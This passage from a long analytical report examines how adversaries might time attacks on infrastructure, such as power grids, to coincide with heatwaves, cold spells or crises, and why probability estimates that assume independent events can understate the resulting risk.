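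Another criticism is that the worst case may be too far-fetched to be useful. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (Sundar, Misra and colleagues, 2019) points out that the model often selects components that are unlikely to fail together, especially when the attacker can disable many. The paper restricts the attack to lines within a certain distance of one point, or to lines that form a connected group. These limits suit a hurricane or a single team of saboteurs but would exclude an adversary able to act in several regions at once, so the right limit depends on how hard it is to coordinate such attacks.

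### What simple network models miss in real grids

By 2010, several papers had used maps of power grids to assess their vulnerability, and some had attracted attention from governments and the press. One paper argued that attacks on nodes carrying little power could cause disproportionately large failures, while another drew the opposite conclusion from similar data.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested whether *topological* models, which consider only how nodes are connected, reliably show how vulnerable a grid is. They simulated random failures and four kinds of attack on 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America and on a standard test network. They measured the damage in three ways: the average route length between nodes; *connectivity loss*, the average share of generators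 that a node could no longer reach; and the size of the blackout in a model that approximated the physics of power flow. The physical model also disconnected overloaded lines and adjusted generation or cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand.

The physics matters because electricity divides among all available routes, with more flowing along those that impede it less. If the nine nodes in the earlier example formed a grid with identical lines, and all the power flowed from West to East, 60% would pass through Centre and 40% through the detour. In the Motter-Lai model, all of it would pass through Centre. In some other topological models, a failed node's load moves to its immediate neighbours, whereas in a real grid the extra power may appear on distant lines.

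Hines and colleagues found that connectivity loss predicted blackout size poorly. The correlation across all simulations was 0.477, where 1 would be a perfect match, and many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. The worst kind of attack also differed across the three measures. Removing the nodes that lay on the largest number of shortest routes was worst for route length, removing the nodes with the most links was worst for connectivity loss, and removing the nodes carrying the most power was worst for blackout size.

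But random and targeted damage still had different effects in the physical model. Random failure of ten nodes caused an average blackout of 20%, compared with 72% when the ten nodes carrying the most power failed. Attacks on the nodes carrying the least power caused an average blackout of only 5%, which contradicts the claim that such attacks are especially dangerous.

These results weaken Motter and Lai's estimate for the western United States, because it measures how much of the grid stays connected rather than how many people lose power. But the objection about neighbours does not apply to their model, which recalculates routes across the whole network. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) found that a version of the Motter-Lai model can produce failures far from the original one. The model resembles a real grid in that respect, even though it gets the flows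 wrong.

Standard attacker-defender models compare a grid before an attack with the same grid after operators have settled it into a new steady state. They leave out the period in between, when overloaded lines may switch off automatically before anyone can act. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (Chio, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) adds this step. In its model, the attacker disables some lines, the power redistributes, and overloaded lines switch off before the operator responds.

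They ran both versions on benchmark grids of 14 to 4,661 nodes. Including the automatic failures raised the worst-case loss of supply by an average of 60.8% under typical conditions and 135.6% under heavy load. The increase was largest for the smallest attacks. It averaged 161.5% under typical conditions and 423.3% under heavy load when one line was disabled, compared with 24.6% and 54.6% when eight were.

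The standard model therefore understates the damage most when a small attack hits an already strained grid, which is what an adversary exploiting another shock would look for. How much it understates the damage is less certain for real grids. Chio and colleagues checked for overloads only once after each attack, so they may have missed later failures. They also assumed that the operator had full control of the surviving grid, but some of that control may be lost in a real emergency.

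## How an attacker chooses the moment

A power grid is under heavy load only some of the time, so an attacker who can disable part of it has to decide whether to act now or wait for a day when the damage would be greater. The defender may fix the weakness while the attacker waits, but an attack usually shows the defender what to fix.

### Acting now or waiting

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, put this choice into a short mathematical model. They were thinking of ways into a rival's computers, for spying or sabotage, but the reasoning applies to any capability that an attacker can lose. It involves four quantities:

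- The *stakes*, *s*, are what the attacker would gain by acting now. The attacker knows today's stakes and how often higher ones occur, but not when they will next occur.
- *Stealth*, *S*, is the probability that the capability will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- *Persistence*, *P*, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker leaves it unused.
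- The *discount factor*, *w*, is what a gain in the next period is worth today. At 0.9, the attacker values it at 90% of the same gain now.

Even an attack that everyone notices has high stealth in this sense if the victim is too slow or too poor to close the gap.

The attacker sets a threshold, acts whenever the stakes reach it, and otherwise waits. If *q* is the probability of reaching the threshold in any one period and *G* is the average gain when that happens, the capability's value, *V*, is

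*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*

With probability *q* the attacker acts, gains *G* and may be able to use the capability again. Otherwise the attacker gains nothing yet but may still have the capability next time. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. The rule also has a simpler form. Acting is worth *s* + *wSV* to the attacker and waiting is worth *wPV*, so it pays to act when

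*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the future value that the attacker can expect to lose by acting now.

Take the earlier invented attack, which was responsible for 10 units of harm on a mild day and 26 in a cold spell, not counting the harm that the cold would have done anyway. Suppose that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, that each month has a 20% chance of a cold spell, and that *w* is 0.9. The attacker can strike at the first chance, whatever the weather, or hold out for the cold:

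| Capability | *P* | *S* | Value if used at the first chance | Value if kept for a cold spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable, works once | 0.95 | 0 | 13.2 | 16.5 |
| Perishable, works once | 0.5 | 0 | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| Durable, reusable | 0.95 | 0.8 | 47.1 | 30.2 |
| Perishable, works once, harm in the cold is 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 28.0 | 31.3 |

Waiting is the better choice in the first row because the attacker has only a one in six chance of losing the capability before the cold arrives. In the second row that chance is two in three, so attacking at once is better. The owner of a reusable capability also has little reason to wait, since an attack in mild weather will probably not prevent another in the cold. But if a cold spell would make the harm high enough, as in the last row, waiting is better even when the capability will probably expire first.

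Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the rule with a die whose roll sets the stakes from 1 to 6. They assume that using a capability halves its chance of survival. If persistence, the chance that a capability survives unused, is only 10%, the best policy is to act on any roll. At 80% it is to wait for a 3 or higher, and at 100% for a 4 or higher. If the payoffs instead double with each face, from 1 to 32, the formula raises the threshold at 100% persistence to a 5. Axelrod and Iliev argue that international crises are more like the doubling die, because the most important events matter far more than typical ones.

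Defenders who fix weaknesses quickly can therefore provoke earlier attacks. In the table, a fall in persistence from 0.95 to 0.5 makes a patient attacker strike immediately, though it also cuts the capability's value to the attacker from 16.5 to 13.2. Axelrod and Iliev expected a similar effect from the growing market in *zero-day exploits*, which use previously unknown software flaws. The more people search for flaws, the sooner someone else is likely to find the one an attacker is saving. However, in the data they cite, which are now more than a decade old, people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years, so an unused exploit could last a long time.

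Axelrod and Iliev also applied their model to real cases. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four zero-day exploits and so probably had low persistence. It was also built to avoid notice and escaped detection for 17 months. Both features favour early use, and its makers apparently used it early. China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 fits the model less well. China supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, and when it cut them off during a dispute over a detained trawler captain, Japan released him within three days. Importing countries then invested in other sources, so the same threat would not work again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a more important dispute.

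These cases are weak tests of the model. Nobody measured the stakes, stealth or persistence beforehand, and the explanations vary to suit the outcome, so the model can fit almost any timing. For example, Axelrod and Iliev attribute Iran's hasty cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to high stakes, but China's haste over rare earths to a mistake.

### Predictable and unforeseen opportunities

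In the model, an attacker cannot tell when the stakes will rise, but many vulnerable periods are predictable. Winter comes every year, and public holidays and elections have known dates. An attacker who knew when the next cold spell would come would wait up to six months for it with the durable single-use capability in the table, and up to one month with the perishable one.

A known date also lets an attacker finish preparing just beforehand, leaving the defender little time to discover the preparations. But the defender can plan around the date too, by arranging extra staff or postponing maintenance.

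Neither side gets advance notice of an earthquake, a new epidemic or a sudden military confrontation. If gaining access to a control system takes four months and the crisis lasts six weeks, only an attacker who already has access can exploit the crisis. The attacker therefore has to put effort into getting and keeping access that may never be worth using. Because an attacker with access can wait for a crisis, attacks and crises can coincide far more often than they would by chance.

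### Access held in reserve

US officials believe that China has been preparing in this way. Their fullest public account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners. It concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the agencies attribute to the Chinese state. They confirmed that the group had entered the networks of several infrastructure organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, in the continental United States and in territories including Guam. They assessed with high confidence that it was positioning itself to disrupt physical operations, and were concerned that it might do so in a crisis or war.

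The agencies inferred this purpose from the group's behaviour. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and once inside it did very little. It returned to the same organisations, often over several years, to make sure its access still worked. In some networks it had kept access for at least five years. Axelrod and Iliev treat persistence as a fixed number in their model, but these intruders were apparently working to keep it high.

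This is good evidence that someone was preparing an attack and holding it back, but weaker evidence of what would trigger it, since neither the targets nor the intruders' inactivity shows that. China might also value the access as a threat that discourages the United States from intervening in a war, and the threat could work even if China never carried it out.

The assessment has changed little since. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 annual threat assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, describes Volt Typhoon as a campaign to gain access "for attacks during crisis or conflict". China's embassy in Washington rejected that year's assessment. Its spokesperson said the United States had long "hyped up" the threat from China to justify its own military dominance, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*.

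In its March 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that China and Russia were continuing their "pre-positioning efforts" for cyberattacks on the United States. It judged that Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transport if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, but that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) told Congress in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that several states and ransomware groups were seeking access to networks to gather intelligence, make money and "create options for future disruption". *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) praised the analysis of cyber threats overall but criticised the agencies for hedging on specific operations already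 under way.

CISA was less guarded in May 2026, when it launched CI Fortify, an initiative to help infrastructure operators keep working during a conflict. On the initiative's web page, CISA describes Chinese hackers as having placed malware and access points across critical infrastructure, The Washington Times (2026) reports. It also tells operators to assume that in a conflict attackers "will have some access" to the networks that run their equipment, according to Cybersecurity Dive. When officials first publicised the campaign in 2023, they said their goal was to root it out, The Record reports. Operators are now also preparing to isolate their systems and recover quickly. In the model's terms, removing intruders lowers persistence, while isolation and recovery lower the stakes, because an attacker gains less from an attack that operators can quickly undo, even at the worst moment.

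Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens while the stakes are low, since an attacker may be saving its best capabilities. The warning is sound, but it makes their theory hard to disprove, because until a crisis defenders can't tell a hidden capability from one that doesn't exist.

### Evidence that attackers wait

A better test is whether attacks cluster in vulnerable periods, which no single case can show. The attack on Poland's energy system in December 2025 came during harsh weather, but winter lasts for months, so a randomly timed attack would often fall in it. Even a clear cluster would not prove intent, because attacks may succeed more often, or attract more notice, when the victim is under strain.

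The most widely reported figures concern ransomware. The *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), a survey by the security vendor Semperis, found that 52% of respondents who reported being targeted said the attack came on a weekend or holiday. Weekends and about ten weekday holidays make up 31% of the year, so attacks would be nearly two and a half times as frequent on those days as on working days.

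The comparison is valid only if each organisation reported a single attack. An organisation attacked twice on random dates has a 53% chance that at least one attack falls on a weekend or holiday, which would account for the whole result. With five attacks, the chance is 85%. The survey's figure also varies widely between editions. It was 86% in an earlier edition that covered four countries rather than ten, according to BetaNews' *Attackers target holidays and weekends to catch enterprises off guard*. Criminals may have changed their habits between editions, but the change in countries could also explain part of the difference.

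Attackers have a reason to prefer weekends and holidays. BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks targeted at weekends and holidays* reports that in the 2025 survey, 78% of companies cut the staff who monitor their networks by at least half on those days, and 6% had nobody on duty. But even if attackers chose days at random, the serious attacks that victims remember would still cluster on those days, because staff would stop more of the weekday attacks early.

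An attack at night was not necessarily timed to avoid security staff. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* notes that an attacker can act at any hour, while a security officer has to fit in with the working day. A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours uncovered, so most attacks at random times would fall outside working hours.

The survey also found that 60% of attacks followed a merger, a stock-market listing or a round of layoffs. It is impossible to tell whether criminals sought out companies at these times without knowing how many similar companies went through such events and were not attacked.

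Records of when intruders entered a network and when they locked it would be more revealing. If criminals who got in on a Tuesday regularly waited until Saturday, that would be strong evidence of deliberate timing. But such a short wait would carry little risk, since the victim has only a few days to discover them. We could therefore infer little from it about whether a state would wait years for a war.

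The evidence on terrorism covers many more countries and years. In *Earthquakes, hurricanes, and terrorism*, Berrebi and Ostwald (2011) studied 167 countries between 1970 and 2007 and found that deaths from natural disasters were followed by more terrorist attacks and more deaths from terrorism, after controlling for other factors. They suggest that disasters strain governments and create weaknesses that terrorist groups might exploit. Their later study of 176 countries over the same years, *Exploiting the Chaos* (2013), found that disasters led to more terrorism of both domestic and foreign origin, though the choice of targets differed between the two.

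This is consistent with groups seizing an opportunity, but economists José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol offer another explanation. In the abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Suspecting an Earthquakes/Terrorism Link* (2019), they argue that earthquake destruction lowers the *opportunity cost* of rebellion (what people give up by taking part). Someone whose workplace has collapsed has less to lose. Terrorism could then rise after a disaster even if no group had been waiting for one.

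The two explanations predict different timing. If groups were exploiting overstretched police and soldiers, attacks should rise within days or weeks and fall as the emergency ends. If lost jobs were the cause, attacks should rise more slowly and stay high while work remains scarce. Disaster deaths are an imperfect measure of the shock, because weak governments may fail both to enforce building rules and to contain terrorism. Studying earthquakes reduces this problem, since a government cannot influence how strongly the ground shakes. Reporting could bias the results in either direction. Journalists who arrive to cover a disaster may record attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed, while damaged communications may keep others from being reported.

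The case for deliberate waiting is weaker still for influence campaigns. A network of false accounts can usually keep operating after it posts, which gives it high stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's sense. Its owner therefore has little reason to save it for a disaster and can run it all year, switching topics when one strikes. A hostile state would have had something to gain by spreading the false claims about aid after Hurricane Helene in 2024, which led to threats against aid workers. The U.S. Intelligence Community lists disinformation among the tools Russia uses short of open war, and notes that Russia often hides its role. But a surge of falsehoods after a hurricane could come from a campaign that was already running, or from local people passing on rumours. Accounts built up and then left silent until the storm would be better evidence of waiting.

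## Why independent probabilities mislead when an adversary can coordinate

If attackers wait for a vulnerable period, multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability of such a period gives the wrong chance that the two coincide. The error ranges from negligible to enormous.

### Independence and common causes

Two events are *independent* if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. A more general rule holds whether or not the events are independent:

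P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(B | A), the *conditional probability* of B given A, is how likely B is if A happens. A and B are *dependent* if P(B | A) differs from P(B).

Engineers know this problem from *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause disables several components at once. Suppose a hospital has two emergency generators, each of which fails in 1% of power cuts. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of power cuts. But if both generators are in the same basement, and flooding there causes half of each one's failures, both fail in at least 0.5% of power cuts, which is at least 50 times as often.

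An engineer can discover this dependence by inspecting the basement, but a single adversary can also cause failures that have no physical connection, such as a fire at a substation and a computer virus in a hospital. No inspection of the equipment would reveal that those failures share a cause.

### How much timing can change the odds

Suppose that a country has 14 vulnerable days a year, and that the chance of a serious attack in any one year is 2%. If the attacker picks a day at random, the chance that it is a vulnerable one is 14/365, or 3.8%. The chance of an attack in a vulnerable period is then 2% × 3.8%, about 0.08% a year, or once in 1,300 years. If the attacker always waits for a vulnerable day, the 3.8% becomes 100% and the chance of coincidence rises to as much as 2%, or once in 50 years. That is 26 times higher, with no increase in the number of attacks. (It is "as much as" 2%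 because an attacker who waits may lose the capability first.)

Assuming independence can cause a larger error when the vulnerable period is rarer. With 180 vulnerable days a year, perfect timing would only double the chance that an attack falls on one of them.

Even an analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can set limits on the chance of coincidence. If A has probability *p* and B has probability *q*, then

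max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

The upper limit exists because two events cannot coincide more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit matters only when both are common. A hospital that is short of beds on 60% of days and short of staff on 70% must be short of both on at least 30%.

In the timing example, a randomly chosen day has a 3.8% chance of being vulnerable and about a 0.0055% chance (2%/365) of an attack. Under the limits, the chance of both is therefore between zero and 0.0055%, which adds up to between zero and 2% over a year. It would be zero if the attacker always avoided vulnerable periods, perhaps because snow blocked the roads.

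These limits treat *p* as fixed, but an adversary may also raise *p*. A cold spell that makes an attack more rewarding may tempt people who would not otherwise have attacked. If they raise the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 5%, the chance that an attack and a cold spell coincide can be as high as 5%. The formula still holds with the new *p*, but an analyst who took the 2% from past records would set the limit too low. An adversary who also causes the first shock raises *q* too.

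### When dependence lowers the risk

Suppose a society faces five possible shocks, each with a 2% chance of happening in some period, and any one of them would be a catastrophe. If the shocks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If they always coincide, it is only 2%, because either all five happen or none do. In this example, dependence cuts the chance of catastrophe by almost four-fifths, but any catastrophe that does happen includes all five shocks.

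The comparison reverses if a catastrophe requires more than one shock:

| Shocks needed for a catastrophe | Chance if independent | Chance if all five always coincide | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 9.6% | 2% | 10% |
| At least two | 0.38% | 2% | 5% |
| At least three | 0.008% | 2% | 3.3% |
| All five | 0.0000003% | 2% | 2% |

Each shock has a 2% chance in every version, so the average number of shocks is the same. Dependence changes only how the shocks are grouped, and it raises the risk of catastrophe mainly when a catastrophe requires several shocks together. In the last row, it raises that risk by a factor of about six million.

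The final column gives the highest chance of catastrophe that any form of dependence between the shocks could produce. The worst case is for all five shocks to coincide only if a catastrophe requires all five. If two are enough, the worst case is for them to arrive in pairs, because three more would add nothing once society had collapsed. If one is enough, the worst case is for them never to coincide. An adversary who wants a catastrophe therefore has reason to combine shocks only if a single one would not cause it.

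### The price of ignoring dependence

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009) studied this problem in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, for planners who know how likely each event is but not how the events depend on one another. They define a plan's *correlation gap* as its expected cost under the worst possible dependence divided by its expected cost if the events are independent.

The gap is small when costs are *submodular*, meaning that an event adds no more to the total after other events than it would without them. The interaction effect is then zero or negative. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if further events also never reduce the total cost, the gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, however many events there are.

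In their example of the limit, the cost is 1 if one or more of *n* possible events happens, and each event has probability 1/*n*. In the worst case the events never overlap, so exactly one always happens and the expected cost is 1. If they are independent, there is a chance that none happens, and the expected cost falls towards 0.63 as *n* grows. Assuming independence therefore understates the cost here by a factor of at most about 1.58, and most estimates of catastrophic risk are uncertain by far more.

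When costs are *supermodular*, each further event adds at least as much as it would have added on its own, so the interaction effect is zero or positive. The worst case is then for the events to overlap as much as possible, and the gap can grow exponentially with the number of events. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a planner who has to supply several places from one source. With ten places, the figures are as follows:

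- Each place has a 50% chance of requesting one unit.
- Before the requests arrive, the planner can buy capacity for up to nine units at a cost of 1 each. Capacity for ten costs 12 in total.
- After the requests arrive, each missing unit costs 1,024.

If the requests are independent, all ten places make a request only once in 1,024 times. Buying nine units then has an expected cost of 9 + 1 = 10, which is less than 12. But if the places always make their requests together, the planner is one unit short half the time, and the expected cost of the same plan is 9 + 512 = 521. With twenty places and the matching prices, the expected cost would exceed 500,000.

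A later version of the paper, *Price of Correlations in Stochastic Optimization*, uses the term *price of correlations* for the loss a planner incurs by ignoring dependence. A wrong probability does harm only if it changes a decision. In the ten-place example, the loss is large because assuming independence led the planner to buy the wrong amount. If capacity for ten units had cost 9.5 in total, the planner would have bought all ten under either assumption, and ignoring dependence would have caused no loss.

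Dependence between shocks can be harmful even when no pair has a positive interaction effect. Another of the 2009 examples, restated in terms of disaster relief, has ten regions with ten sites each, and each relief team can help one site in every region. Two damaged sites never need more than two teams, so no pair has a positive interaction effect. But the number of teams needed equals the number of damaged sites in the worst-hit region. If each site has an independent 10% chance of damage, the average need is between two and three teams. If the damage always strikes all ten sites in one region and none elsewhere, the average number of damaged sites is the same, but the need is always ten teams.

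### Whether analysts can estimate the chance of an attack

US agencies have long ranked terrorist threats to infrastructure with a simple formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

One formula for risk multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds), and consequence (the harm it does if it succeeds). In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three, among other faults.

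The invented attack from earlier adds 10 units of harm on a mild day and 26 in a cold spell. If the 14 vulnerable days are the cold ones, an attack on a random day of the year adds 10.6 units on average. With a 2% chance of attack and certain success, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.21 units a year. But if the attacker always waits for the cold, expected harm is 0.52 units, nearly two and a half times as much. Expected harm rises far less than the chance of coincidence, which rises 26-fold, because a badly timed attack still does harm. If the attack were harmless except in the cold, expected harm would also rise 26-fold.

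Despite this problem, risk can still be broken into threat, vulnerability and consequences. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged it "philosophically suitable" to treat risk as a function of these three parts. A function can be more flexible than a product because it can let the consequences depend on when the attack comes. *On the Complex Quantification of Risk* also points out that the probability of a threat, its timing and the condition of the target can all depend on one another.

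Analysts disagree more sharply about whether anyone can estimate the probability of an attack at all. In 2010 the risk analyst Barry Ezell and several colleagues argued that conditioning a probability on current knowledge was fundamentally the same for terrorism as for natural hazards or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers can respond to the estimate itself. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who knows the ranking may avoid the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too difficult. The middle one then becomes the most likely. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might pick whatever the experts rated most likely to succeed. Whether the ranking is right therefore depends on how the attacker uses it.

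Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because attackers may still know more than defenders. In an example from Brown and Cox, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can prepare for only one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

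An attacker with no further information chooses B, so the defender does best to concentrate on B. This results in 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 if the defender prepares for both plans. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not, which has a 40% chance of happening. Concentrating on B then results in 180,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 for preparing for both. The attacker's research, which the defender may know nothing about, raises the probability of plan A from zero to 40%.

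Brown and Cox add that an attacker able to research both plans might call off the attack, since there is a 28% chance that neither would work. They describe this as the lowest-risk case for the defender. But the chance of a *successful* attack would be 72%, compared with 60% if the attacker simply gambled on B. Better information makes attacks less frequent in this example, but more of them succeed. (The 72% also assumes that the two plans' chances of success are independent.)

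Past records can mislead in a similar way. In another of their examples, 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks. Type A looks more dangerous only because skilled attackers carried out most of the type A attacks, while less skilled attackers carried out nearly all of type B. Skilled attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, and less skilled attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. Both groups succeeded about twice as often with type B, so if the defender strengthens protection against type A and the attackers switch to type B, their success rate will roughly double.

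Timing raises the same difficulty. Brown and Cox point out that more patient attackers succeed more often on average, so the "vulnerability" in the formula depends partly on the attacker's patience, and engineers cannot work it out from the target alone.

Ezell and a colleague responded in a letter that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox argued in their reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

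They also disputed Ezell's evidence that forecasting had improved. He had cited the 80% accuracy standard set for a US military system for predicting political crises. But an evaluation of the system had found that naive models could come close to this standard by predicting that whatever was already happening would continue. Such models miss every new outbreak of conflict, which is what a defender most needs to foresee.

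The counterexamples refute the claim that attack probabilities work just like those of earthquakes, but they do not show how often the formula ranks real targets wrongly. Ezell was right that this remained untested. Brown and Cox propose instead choosing the defence that limits the expected loss across all the attack probabilities the defender cannot rule out. This protects against surprises, but in the two-plan example, preparing for both plans leads to 60,000 extra expected deaths if the attacker turns out to have no further information. And if a defender can rule out very little, some probability in the range can justify almost any precaution.

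### Modelling the attacker's choice

*Adversarial risk analysis* is an attempt to keep using probabilities while accounting for the attacker's reasoning. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) developed it by combining statistical risk analysis with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others choose. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that conventional risk analysis cannot represent an intelligent opponent's strategy, and that standard game theory unrealistically assumes the players share a good deal of knowledge about one another.

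In this method, the analyst advises only one side, usually the defender. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial risk analysis*, describe how the analyst sets out beliefs about what the opponent wants, knows and can do, and about how the opponent reasons, then solves the problem from the opponent's point of view. Because the beliefs are uncertain, the result is a probability for each action the opponent might take, which the defender can plan against. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) notes that, unlike in game theory, the two sides' beliefs need not match, and the analyst does not look for an equilibrium (a set of choices that no player would want to change alone).

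In the timing example, a defender might see a 25% chance that a would-be attacker is patient and has a capability that will last. Such an attacker would wait for a vulnerable day, and any other would strike on a random day. The chance that an attack falls on a vulnerable day is then 25% + 75% × 3.8%, or about 28%, and the yearly chance of such an attack is 0.56%. This is seven times the estimate based on independence and about a quarter of the upper limit.

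The 25% is still a judgement, and Brown and Cox's objection applies to it. The calculation leaves out any attacker capability that the defender has never imagined. But the method shows which belief matters. If the chance of a patient attacker were 10% instead, the answer would fall to 0.27%, so intelligence about whether attackers are holding access in reserve would be more useful than a better count of cold days.

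### How estimates of catastrophic risk treat interactions

In 2022, Congress asked for an official US assessment of global catastrophic risk. The resulting RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It summarises the likelihood of each separately. For example, a volcanic supereruption has an annual probability of about 0.0067%, while estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

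Willis and colleagues name interactions among the hazards as one of four factors behind changes in the risk, and they say that AI amplifies the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. But readers cannot tell from separate likelihoods how often two hazards would coincide.

The limits given earlier are still somewhat informative for natural hazards. The chance of a supereruption is about 0.2% over 30 years, the period Congress asked about. No adversary can cause a supereruption, so the chance that someone exploits one in that time cannot exceed 0.2%, however good their timing. But if the probability of nuclear war could be anything from near zero to 80%, the upper limit on the chance that a nuclear war coincides with another shock is almost as uncertain.

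Other researchers have tried to estimate the links directly. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) used a World Economic Forum survey in which more than 1,000 experts rated the likelihood of 50 global risks and named pairs that influenced each other. This gave 515 links, so the average risk was linked to about 20 others. The researchers then searched news reports, articles and websites to determine which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012.

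In their model, an inactive risk can start in any month by itself or because an active neighbour sets it off. They compare this to houses in a city, some of which catch fire on their own while others catch fire from the house next door. The probability that a risk starts in a given month is

1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + …))

where *a* is the risk's own rate of starting and each *b* is the rate at which one active neighbour sets it off. A version with links fitted the historical record significantly better than a version in which every *b* was zero. This is evidence that treating global risks as independent loses information, even when nobody is coordinating them.

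The model is of little use for studying deliberate timing, however, because it treats every start as random. Szymanski and colleagues justify this by arguing that many small events around the world can trigger each risk, which blurs any local pattern. An adversary who waited for a particular combination of active risks would break that assumption. For instance, they found that cyberattacks were fairly likely to start but unlikely to set off other risks. That finding describes typical cyberattacks, and one timed to do the most damage could behave differently. The model's links also run equally in both directions, so they don't show whether a financial crisis makes unrest more likely or the reverse, which an adversary would want to know when choosing which shock to cause first.

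*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, from Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, starts from the harm instead, projecting 19 indicators, such as economic growth and trade, through five disaster scenarios up to 2075. The world economy recovered within 25 years of even a very severe single catastrophe, but there might be no visible recovery in that time after several in quick succession around the middle of the period. When three to five catastrophes were combined with a "modest interaction effect", the economy declined so steeply that the paper describes the decline as a path towards extinction.

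That last result depends on an interaction effect that was assumed, not measured. The model also leaves out deaths, so the step from economic decline to extinction is speculative. The scenarios don't include a probability that three to five catastrophes would strike together. If three given catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance of falling in the critical years, the chance that all three did would be 0.1%. If one actor could time all three, that chance could be as high as 10%.

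## Attacks on power grids during extreme weather

A grid operator keeps spare capacity for hot afternoons and cold evenings. When extreme weather uses up that capacity, an attack the operator could otherwise have absorbed may leave people without electricity. Researchers have modelled such attacks during a heatwave in New York State and hurricanes in Hawaii and Florida, and there is evidence from real attacks in Poland and Ukraine in recent winters.

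### A heatwave and a cyberattack in New York

*Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (Avraam, Ceferino and Dvorkin, 2022) simulated four versions of a summer day on New York State's grid: an ordinary day, a heatwave, a cyberattack on an ordinary day, and a cyberattack with the same resources during the heatwave. It measured the harm as *unserved load*, the electricity demand that the grid cannot meet.

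The study uses an attacker-defender model, in which the attacker has a fixed budget for reducing the amount of electricity that power stations can generate and lines can carry. The model represents the grid as 16 nodes joined by 17 lines, and at every node in every hour

generation + net imports + unserved load = demand

Line capacities limit the imports, and a simplified version of the physics of power flow determines how electricity divides among the lines.

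An exact solution would involve tens of thousands of yes-or-no variables. Avraam and colleagues therefore solved each hour separately, with the attacker's budget spread evenly over the day. They used the result as the starting point for a faster method that could move the budget between hours but can miss the worst possible attack.

For the heatwave, they raised demand by 9% everywhere and at all hours. They started from a climate study in which the largest projected rise in New York City's peak demand by 2050 was 7.5%, and added a fifth because actual peaks can differ from predicted ones. The results were as follows:

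| | Heatwave alone | Cyberattack alone | Both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unserved load in the worst-hit region at 5 pm | 0% | 4% | 13% | 9 points |
| Unserved load in the whole state at 5 pm | 0 | 253 MW | 722 MW | 469 MW |
| Unserved electricity over the day | 0 | 408 MWh | 2,401 MWh | 1,993 MWh |
| Hours with unserved load | 0 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
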